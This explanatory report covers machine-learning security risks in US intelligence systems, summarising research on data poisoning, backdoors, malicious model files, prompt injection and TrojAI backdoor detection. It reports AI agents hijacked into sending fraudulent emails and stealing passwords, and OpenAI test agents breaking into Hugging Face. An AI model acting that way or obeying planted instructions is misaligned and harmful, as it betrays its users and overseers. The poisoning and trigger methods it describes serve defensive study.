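# How advances in machine learning create security weaknesses in intelligence agencies' systems, and how agencies assess them

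## What are intelligence community systems, and where is machine learning used in them?

Machine learning is a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Intelligence agencies use it to find objects in satellite pictures, translate foreign speech and text, sort intercepted messages and help analysts write reports. Each use gives an adversary something new to attack, such as the examples a system learned from or the documents it processes. AI has also made it easier to find flaws in the ordinary software that all agencies run. The United States has published more about these weaknesses than most countries, although much of its agencies' use of AI remains secret.

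### The agencies and their networks

The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 organizations that collect and analyse intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them. *Members of the IC*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), divides them into two independent agencies (ODNI itself and the Central Intelligence Agency, or CIA), nine parts of the Defense Department and seven parts of other departments, including the FBI and the intelligence offices of State, Treasury and Energy. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and electronic signals, and also defends government networks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery, much of it from satellites that the National Reconnaissance Office operates. The CIA recruits human sources abroad. NSA and NGA are part of the Defense Department and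 serve military commanders as well as policymakers, so it is often hard to distinguish intelligence systems from military ones.

Most of the computers these agencies rely on are national security systems, a legal category with its own security rules. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarizes the definition in 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6) as a system that the federal government, or someone acting for it, operates for intelligence activities, for codes and codebreaking related to national security, for the command of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. The category also includes systems that hold classified information, but a system used for one of the listed purposes qualifies even if it holds none.

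Agencies keep classified information on networks that have no open connection to the internet, and they keep classification levels separate. In the Defense Department, SIPRNet carries secret material and JWICS carries top secret material. A file moving between networks passes through a guard, a device or procedure that inspects it and lets it travel only in approved directions. On the department's scale of "impact levels" for cloud computing, Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified data and Level 6 is for data up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

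A breach that came to light in November 2026 illustrates the value of this separation. Hackers got into a system that the CIA, NGA and ODNI used to analyse open-source intelligence, meaning public or commercially sold material such as social media posts and purchased data sets. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the intruders did not put classified material at risk. Separation keeps outsiders from connecting to a classified network, but agencies still bring outside material into it because analysts need it. For example, Maven Smart System, a military intelligence and targeting platform, puts satellite intelligence, reports on friendly units and social media posts into one interface (Breaking Defense, 2025). The way these systems work suggests that an adversary who cannot reach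 such a network may still be able to write something that ends up on it, though the November breach is not an example of this.

### What the agencies use machine learning for

Imagery analysis is the best documented use. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, outlined the process in remarks published in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. People first label objects, such as trucks and launchers, in a large set of pictures. A computer then goes through the pictures repeatedly, adjusting a long list of numbers until its answers match the labels. This adjustment is called training, and the numbers are the model's weights, which determine how the trained model behaves. Running the trained model on a new picture is called inference. The result is a detection, usually a box around part of the image with a guess at what the box contains.

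NGA does this on a large scale. Markham's *National Security Space Programs* (2026), the deputy director's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports more than 30,000 active users and "millions of detections" for the agency's Maven program. Military commands had told the agency that Maven cut the time needed to find an object of interest by as much as 80 percent in some cases. Markham also said that automated tools at NGA's regional data centers, including ones that spot changes between images, do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. The testimony gives figures for speed and volume but no error rates, so an outsider cannot tell how often the detections are right, let alone how often they would be right if someone were trying to fool the software.

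It is also unclear how often a person checks the models' output. Maven Smart System draws on these detections. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video with a yellow box, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. But NGA also circulates some products that no analyst has handled, with a notice that the contents have "not been touched by human hands", Whitworth told reporters in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The notice can help a commander decide how much to trust a product, but it does not replace an analyst's check.

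Before chatbots were common, the CIA was already using AI to translate and to alert off-duty analysts to developments worth coming in for, a former deputy director told Fortune (2024). NSA officials have publicly described using AI for "speaker identification" and "human language processing", according to a court complaint by the ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organization. The NSA's main difficulty is volume, and AI is used there for triage, which means deciding which intercepted items a person should look at. At a conference in September 2026, the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, said it was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more" (Defense One, 2026). It is unclear from his wording how much of this the agency was already doing.

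Large language models have expanded what triage can include. These models train on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, and can then answer questions, summarize and write computer code. Earlier tools could search intercepted messages, but an article in Just Security points out that a language model can also combine information from thousands of documents and interpret slang or allusion. The article's main concern is how this affects the privacy of Americans whose messages the NSA holds.

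Analysts have used chat assistants of this kind for several years. More than 7,000 NSA analysts had begun using generative AI, which produces text or images on request, by July 2024, according to Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says* (2024). In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards. Ellis said that within a decade officers will manage teams of agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for example by searching a database, running code or sending a message.

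The military already uses agents widely on its unclassified systems. GenAI.mil, the chat platform of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the War Department), opened in December 2025. Within five months, more than 1.3 million people had used it and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Less is public about AI use on classified networks. According to CSIS, Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model to run on them, and it supplied the language functions in Maven Smart System, including a tool for analysing documents that users upload and another that gives assistants access to an organization's own information and tools. The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the model. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI,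 Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Federal News Network could not establish when the models would arrive or exactly what they would do there.

Intelligence agencies are under pressure to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the military and the IC to speed up their use of advanced AI while protecting it from foreign theft and manipulation (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). By September, the NSA was planning a new AI center and the CIA had opened an office to deal with technology companies (Collins, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). The agencies are buying most of this technology rather than building it. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in his own assessment in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National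 Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

### What can go wrong

Computer security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can see it. Integrity means nobody has altered the information, or the programs that handle it, without permission. Availability means a system works when its users need it. A system can lose any of these without an attack. In November 2026, for example, the NSA's internal classified network was down for days, and officials said hackers were not the cause.

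AI systems need the same protection, but they can fail in ways that ordinary programs do not. The NSA set up the AI Security Center to address this problem, and its then director, Paul Nakasone, announced the center in Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023). The center defines its task as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", a phrase still on its current web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The new name follows a September 29, 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so only the wording changes.

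The NSA's phrase is a convenient way to sort the attacks. AI-assisted hacking needs its own row because the software under attack doesn't have to contain any AI.

| What goes wrong | Attack | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the wrong thing | Data poisoning | Plants material in training data to change what a model learns |
| Learning the wrong thing | Backdoor | Hides behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a chosen trigger |
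| Doing the wrong thing | Evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model misreads it |
| Doing the wrong thing | Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads and then obeys |
| Revealing the wrong thing | Leakage | Extracts information that a model learned in training or received while in use |
| Failure of ordinary software | AI-assisted hacking | Uses AI to find and exploit flaws in the programs and networks around the model |

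The categories overlap. For example, a prompt injection makes a model do the wrong thing, which may be revealing a secret. The November breach may be a case of AI-assisted hacking. Some of the people who described the intrusion believed the hackers had used Artex, a publicly available AI hacking tool, although investigators did not know who the hackers were.

### An example: the analyst's assistant

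These attacks are easier to follow with one example system in mind. Suppose an agency builds an assistant for analysts who study a foreign navy. Most parts of this hypothetical assistant have public counterparts.

Its core is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May 2026 that the department's agreements for classified networks included providers of "open source" models, and Breaking Defense quoted him as calling this a new effort. The agency's engineers download the weights, copy them onto a classified network and train the model a little further on the agency's own past reports. Building on someone else's model is common, but it makes the agency's security depend on everything that happened to the model earlier. IARPA's *TrojAI*, a description of the IC research agency's program on backdoors,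 makes the same point about AI in general.

An analyst might ask the assistant what has changed at a certain shipyard since the spring. The model's training data doesn't include anything that recent, so the system uses retrieval, in which a search program finds the passages in stored documents that best match the question and gives them to the model. The program searches a collection of classified reports and a collection of open-source material, such as news articles and social media posts, that the agency has copied in from the internet. The model receives the question, the classified passages and the public ones as one long piece of text, and writes an answer from them. The assistant is also an agent with a tool for sending messages, so it can send the answer to a colleague if the analyst asks.

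Every row of the table applies to this system. Outsiders made the model's weights and wrote much of the open-source collection. If the analyst adds a photograph of the shipyard, the model may misread it. The model handles secrets and can send them in a message, even if only within the classified network. The search program, the message tool and the underlying servers have the same kinds of flaws as other software.

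An agency can also let a model's developer run it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around its models. With an open-weight model, the agency can inspect and test the weights itself, and no company can change or withdraw them. But the agency has to provide its own safeguards and people who can maintain them.

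### What an outsider cannot see

Most of the information needed to judge the risk to a real system is classified, including which model it runs, what data the model was trained on, what tools it can use, how it performed in testing and whether anyone has attacked it. Even CSIS's account of Maven Smart System, one of the most detailed available to the public, relies on unpublished documents from Palantir, the contractor that builds it. The ACLU sued in 2024 because the NSA had not released its AI studies and plans in response to a records request. According to the complaint, inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA had found basic gaps in how the NSA tracks its own AI capabilities, which suggests that the agency itself did not then have a complete record of them.

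Outside researchers work around this by attacking similar models in the open and extrapolating from the results. How well those results apply to the agencies' systems depends on details the agencies do not publish, such as how a guard filters incoming files or whether a person must approve an assistant's messages. The lack of reported attacks on classified AI systems is weak evidence that none have happened. Even the November breach, which involved only unclassified information, became public through officials and others who spoke anonymously.

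## How can an adversary tamper with the data, models and software that agencies take from outside?

The analyst's assistant described above depends on many people outside the agency. Some write web pages, others gather the pages into datasets, a company trains a model on the datasets, and outside programmers maintain the software that loads the model. Security specialists call this sequence a supply chain, and an adversary can interfere with any part of it. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks on public data and models, but none of the cases below involved a classified system.

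### Buying part of a dataset

Many image datasets are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as copies. Their publishers instead release a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, the registration lapses and anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new images with the original captions.

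Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning and calculated its cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it was released, 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

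The researchers then checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones from domains that $1,000 could buy, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the label the attacker wanted in 60 percent of cases. A second attack, meant to make a content filter flag a chosen picture as obscene, worked more than 90 percent of the time. An agency that adapted a public image model to satellite pictures might inherit such a planted mistake, but the researchers did not test whether it would survive the extra training.

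A related attack depends on the timing of edits to Wikipedia. Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself twice a month, and the program that makes the copy goes through the articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before the program reaches it gets false text into a permanent copy, even if volunteers undo the edit within minutes, as they usually do. Developers train language models on these copies. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with the FBI and other US and allied cyber agencies, repeats an estimate that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way.

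It is unclear how often anyone does this in practice or what harm it has done. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. More recently, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance jointly with the NSA and other agencies. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. It cites earlier joint reporting but names no victim or incident. The agencies may know of cases they cannot describe.

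### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of poisoned text needed to attack a language model grows with the size of its training data. Researchers used to describe that amount as a percentage of the training text, which was reassuring because even a small percentage of a large model's training text would be an enormous amount of writing. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

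They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each standard training run used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

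They measured the attack's effect by comparing how unpredictable a model's writing was with and without the trigger, using a standard measure called perplexity. A rise of more than 50 meant visibly garbled text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares what the attacker needs for the smallest and largest models under three rules. The 0.1 percent in the last row is the share an earlier experiment assumed an attacker would control.

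| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if the count is fixed | 250 | 250 |
| Documents needed if the attack takes 0.0035% of the text | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% of the text | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

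A developer can't make poisoning harder just by collecting more text, because success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Extra text also gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. One person could write that many, or generate them with a chatbot in an afternoon.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller set of examples. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The agency fine-tunes the analyst's assistant on its own past reports, which an outsider would find it hard to add to, though an insider might not. The researchers point out that developers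 often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

These experiments made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a spy. A subtler behaviour, such as an agent leaking files in certain situations, may take more poisoned documents. The models were also small. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion weights would need to train on 11 trillion tokens, of which 250 documents would be about 0.000004 percent. The team did not test whether the attack would still work at that scale.

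The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one side experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

Finally, the researchers put the poison directly into the training set. A real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters, and a page that ends in hundreds of random tokens looks suspicious. Filtering may not stop a more careful attacker, though. Souly and colleagues cite other work in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training text. Their study shows that a large volume of clean text is no reason for confidence, but it does not show that an outsider can plant a useful backdoor in a model that an agency runs.

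### False stories in open sources

An adversary may be able to mislead analysts without a hidden trigger. For example, a government can set up websites that look like news outlets and publish the same false story on all of them. The NSA counts deliberately inserting false or misleading information into training data as a form of data poisoning.

Such a story can reach the analyst's assistant in two ways. The model's developer may collect the pages for training, and the model may then learn the claim as a fact. Or the agency may copy the pages into its open-source collection, where the search program can find them. The second way probably takes much less effort, because the program can retrieve a single article that closely matches the analyst's question, and on an obscure subject such as one shipyard, few other articles may contradict it. Analysts have always had to deal with planted stories,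 but they could judge the website for themselves. An assistant's summary can hide signs that the website is unreliable unless it cites its sources clearly. The planted page may also contain instructions to the model, which is a separate attack.

It is hard to measure how much planted material changes what models write. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The ratio implies that the US models repeated some of them too. The comparison doesn't show why DeepSeek's models repeated more. They might have picked up the claims from web pages, or DeepSeek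 might have trained them to follow the party line. Only the first would be a case of outsiders contaminating a model.

The usual defences against poisoned data also work less well here. For pages collected from across the web, the NSA suggests looking for agreement, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites. This makes sense against an attacker who controls a few websites, but a propaganda network is designed to make one source look like many, so counting sites could make its stories look more reliable. The agency would need to find out who owns the sites and where each story first appeared. The NSA also recommends fact-checking and removing false statements as far as feasible, but on a live intelligence question the analyst may still be trying to find out whether a statement is false.

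### Model files, look-alike names and shared hosting

Unlike poisoned data, a malicious model file can attack the computer directly, before anyone asks the model a question.

To share a trained model, a developer saves its weights and structure to a file, a step called serialization. Some file formats contain only numbers. Others, including one long used by Python programmers, also contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can add their own instructions to such a file and upload it to a public site. When an engineer loads the model, the attacker's code runs with the engineer's permissions. The model may still work normally, so the engineer may see no sign of the attack.

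According to NCSC-NZ, research in 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious files of this kind to popular model-sharing sites and that the sites' security checks were missing them. The agency gives no figures, so it is hard to say how often a careful organization would encounter one. It also warns that attackers can split malicious code among a model's weights, which antivirus programs may not scan, and reassemble it when the model loads or runs.

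Because classified networks are separated from the internet, such code could not easily send secrets back to its author, but it could still delete files or alter other models.

A simpler trick is to imitate a trusted name. Anyone can open an account on a public repository, a site where programmers share software or models, and choose a name one letter different from a well-known company's. An engineer who mistypes the name or picks the wrong search result then downloads the attacker's version. Software published under the correct name can also be unsafe. NCSC-NZ describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI software library, and people who installed it also installed a program that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers could have used the same method to install spyware.

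An adversary can also attack through a hosting service, which may run many customers' models on the same machines to save money. The attacker signs up as a customer and uploads a malicious model file, which runs the attacker's code when the service loads it. If the barriers between customers are weak, that code may be able to read or replace other customers' models. NCSC-NZ lists resources shared with other customers as a source of vulnerabilities, but does not describe a case.

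The sharing sites themselves are also targets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a leading platform for sharing models. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), government testers at CAISI downloaded the Chinese models they tested from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own servers. An agency could also host models itself, which would avoid sharing machines with strangers, but it would still have to trust the original file.

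### Which attacks the NSA's guidance would stop

The NSA has helped write two sets of advice on these problems. The first, published in May 2025, covers data and is intended partly for owners of national security systems. Several of its ten practices, such as encrypting data and limiting who can see it, apply to any computer system. The practices that deal more directly with poisoning include recording where data came from, having a named person digitally sign each revision and checking files against cryptographic hashes.

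A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If a dataset's publisher lists a hash for every image, downloaders can discard any image that no longer matches, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can't use it to slip altered images into their copies. The publishers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted the checks the researchers recommended.

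Hash checks also reject harmless changes, and ordinary websites resize and replace pictures all the time. By April 2022 about 175 million images in LAION-400M, more than two-fifths of the total, had changed noticeably since the dataset came out. The researchers sampled the domains involved and found no sign of malice. A strict hash check would have thrown out all of these images along with any poisoned ones, which may help explain why some later datasets still came without hashes.

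A hash also proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was calculated, so, as NCSC-NZ notes, it can't reveal tampering before publication. To address this, the NSA recommends that organizations ask developers to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised material. But a developer who missed 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens could honestly certify this. The NSA describes filtering at web scale as a best-effort task for which it cannot yet prescribe precise methods.

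Some of the 2025 advice looks weaker in light of later research. The NSA suggested adding clean training data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that they lose their effect on the model. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that mixing in far more clean data barely reduced the effect. Their side experiment suggests that the order may matter, since training on clean text after the poisoned text did weaken a backdoor. The NSA also says that sudden changes in a model's accuracy are more likely to indicate an attack, while slow changes usually mean the world has changed since training. That may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor doesn't change accuracy until someone uses its trigger.

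The second set of advice, which NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page dates March 13, 2026, covers the rest of the supply chain. It began as an Australian publication, which the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom helped revise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) summarizes the changes and lists the main additions as a review of the organization's risk management, quarantine and testing for outside data, and performance tests for models.

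For the analyst's assistant, the advice would work roughly as follows. Engineers download the model to an isolated machine and check its hash and digital signature against the real publisher's. They scan the file and use a format that holds only weights, which NCSC-NZ says rarely has significant disadvantages. They ask for an AI bill of materials, which lists the data and software that went into the model. They test the model, record the approved version in a register and only then move it to the classified network. Each new version goes through the same process.

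The table matches the main attacks with the measures in both sets of advice. The last column is partly inferred from how the measures work.

| Attack | Most useful measure | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Buying expired domains | A hash for each file, checked at download | Material that was already poisoned when the publisher calculated the hash |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Random copying order, or a delay for review | Subtle edits that reviewers accept |
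| Planting a few hundred documents | Filtering and records of where data came from | Documents that look ordinary |
| Hiding code in a model file | A format that holds only weights | A backdoor in the weights themselves |
| Imitating a trusted name | Digital signatures and a register of approved models | A file from the real publisher, if an attacker has taken over its account |
| Exploiting weak separation at a host | Security reviews and audit rights in contracts | Flaws that neither the host nor the auditor has found |

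The measures are strongest against attacks on files and software, where an engineer can compare a download with a trusted original. They are weaker against poisoned training data because there may be no clean original to compare. An agency that buys a finished model usually cannot inspect the training data and has to rely on what the developer tells it. Both documents are only advice, and outsiders cannot see how closely classified programs follow them.

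### Banning models by country of origin

If an agency can't fully check a model, it can refuse models from suppliers it distrusts. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became law in December 2025, takes this approach to DeepSeek. It gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring agencies and their contractors to remove DeepSeek from the intelligence community's national security systems. The standards must include exceptions for research and for national security purposes, with rules to limit the risk in those cases.

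The law defines what agencies must remove as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". This clearly covers DeepSeek's chat app, which sends users' questions to the company. The definition does not mention model weights, so it is less clear whether agencies must remove weights that they have downloaded and run on their own computers. It is also unclear whether they must remove a model that another company has built from DeepSeek's weights and released under a different name. The Director's standards could settle both questions.

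Section 1532 of the same act goes further for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and NGA. It bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, the related company High Flyer or certain countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent the full Senate a bill that would extend the IC's own ban to every product or service from Chinese entities on any of three US government lists (described in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The lists cover export restrictions, investment restrictions and links to the Chinese military.

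The main argument for a ban is that a model's developer has more opportunity to tamper with it than anyone else. The developer chooses the training data, produces the weights and packages the file, and could insert a backdoor at any of these points, whereas an outsider has to get documents past the developer's filters. A hostile government may be able to force a developer under its control to cooperate. An agency that can't rule out a backdoor by testing has good reason to consider who had the chance to plant one. With a hosted service, the company also sees every question an analyst types, which could reveal what the agency is interested in.

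Supporters can also point to CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four US ones. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. The DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

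The hijacking result matters more for the analyst's assistant, which reads outside documents and can send messages. But it is evidence of poor security, not sabotage, and a US model with the same weakness would be just as dangerous. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick claimed more than the tests established when he said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

Later tests suggest that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to this kind of weakness. In July 2026 CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which is a Chinese company like DeepSeek. The evaluators hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 publicly known methods for each task. None of these attacks hijacked the model. It also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that kept generating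 new attacks, although US models with private weights did better.

A ban also limits which models an agency can use, and how much that matters depends on what the agency needs. Excluding DeepSeek may matter little if the agency can use the best American models, since CAISI found in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. But if the agency wants an open-weight model, a ban on all Chinese models may exclude the best option. According to CAISI, China's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

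A ban also doesn't protect against poisoned data from the open web. Developers in California and Beijing collect many of the same public pages, and a foreign intelligence service can plant documents among them. Enforcing the ban still requires the records that the NSA recommends, because an agency has to know which earlier models its supplier built on.

Still, GLM-5.2's good results don't rule out a backdoor, which is the main argument for a ban. CAISI tested what the model could do, how well it resisted hijacking and which requests it refused, but a model with a backdoor could pass all of these tests because the evaluators would not know what trigger to type. For an assistant that handles secrets, refusing models from a hostile country is a reasonable precaution when a good alternative exists. The alternative needs the same checks on its data and files, since an adversary could have written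 some of the pages it learned from, whatever its developer's nationality.

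## Can an agency tell whether a model contains a hidden backdoor?

An agency can often find a backdoor in a small model if it has similar models for comparison and the backdoor is a kind researchers have studied. Nobody has yet shown how to rule out a backdoor in a large language model. Most of the public evidence comes from TrojAI, a program in which IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, paid teams to build backdoor detectors and had other teams test them.

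### How a backdoor stays hidden

A backdoor makes a model respond to a trigger with a target behaviour. The trigger is something the attacker can put into an input, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a question. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes an early demonstration called BadNets, in which a simple visual mark made an image model mislabel a stop sign. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the trigger produces the target behaviour.

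Ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor because their inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger, and guessing the trigger is impractical. BERT, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers. At a thousand per second, a computer would need about 900 years to try them all, and it would also have to recognize the target behaviour when it appeared.

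Triggers can look ordinary. TrojAI's test teams built some that worked only on one type of road sign or in one part of the picture, and others that were colour filters over the whole image. They also built backdoors that made a model overlook an object. In one example, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal but still mark the others in the herd. A similar backdoor in a satellite imagery model could make it miss a missile launcher.

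The circumstances in which an AI agent runs can trigger a backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that carry out a planted task when their instructions give the user's location as Reykjavik, when the network address falls in a certain range, or when the user writes in a certain language. An attacker who knew an agency's internal addresses could use them as a trigger, and the backdoor would then stay inactive on every outside tester's computer.

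Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor, but someone who can alter the model file can skip the training. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit that changes selected weights directly, which they tested on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. It needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many tests the triggers worked nearly every time, with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

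### How TrojAI tested the detectors

IARPA announced its TrojAI program in February 2019, and work began in 2020. The program assumed a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see how it was trained. The agency that downloaded a model for its analyst's assistant is in the same position.

NIST ran the tests. Over the program, the test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and organized them into rounds. In each round they published one set of models, labeled to show which had backdoors, so that competitors could develop detectors. They kept a second set secret on NIST's computers. In most rounds they also kept a third set secret, to check whether competitors had tuned their detectors to the second. Competitors submitted programs, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. Each program had to examine a model without human help and return the probability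 that the model contained a backdoor.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds added text, object detection, malware detection, software that learns to steer through a simple game and, in 2024, modern language models. The test teams released fewer labelled models as the program went on, because a real buyer would have few. They released 1,000 in the first round and 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

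TrojAI came to rely on a score called ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than it gives a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every backdoored model above every clean one scores 1.0. The score is good for comparing detectors, but an agency can't use it to decide how high a probability should raise an alarm.

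### Looking for traces in the weights

One approach, weight analysis, looks for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model's weights without running the model. The tester collects similar models, some known to be clean and others known to be backdoored, and summarizes each one as a list of numbers, such as the largest, smallest and average weight in each layer. The tester then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the clean models' lists from the backdoored models' lists, and applies it to the suspect model's list.

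The method works because some backdoors leave a visible imbalance. An image classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each label. To score label *c*, the model multiplies each feature it has found in the picture by the matching weight in that row and adds up the results:

score(*c*) = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

The *h* values are the features, which are never negative in most common designs, and the *w* values are the weights in row *c*. Suppose a trigger turns any picture into a "speed limit" sign. The row for that label must produce a high score for every kind of picture, so training gives it unusually large positive weights. A team from the University of California San Diego added up the weights in each row and used a standard statistical test to see whether one total stood out.

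Comparing whole models is harder because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so two models can behave identically but have their weights in different places. One team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by size. For models trained from a random start to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting lowered the score when the models were adapted from a shared original, from 1.0 to 0.80 for one such group, because their weights already lined up and sorting discarded their positions.

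Results varied just as much between tasks. One weight-analysis detector scored 0.99 on a set of PDF malware detectors and 0.95 on a text round, but 0.75 on an object-detection round. A second weight-analysis method did little better than guessing on the same object-detection round.

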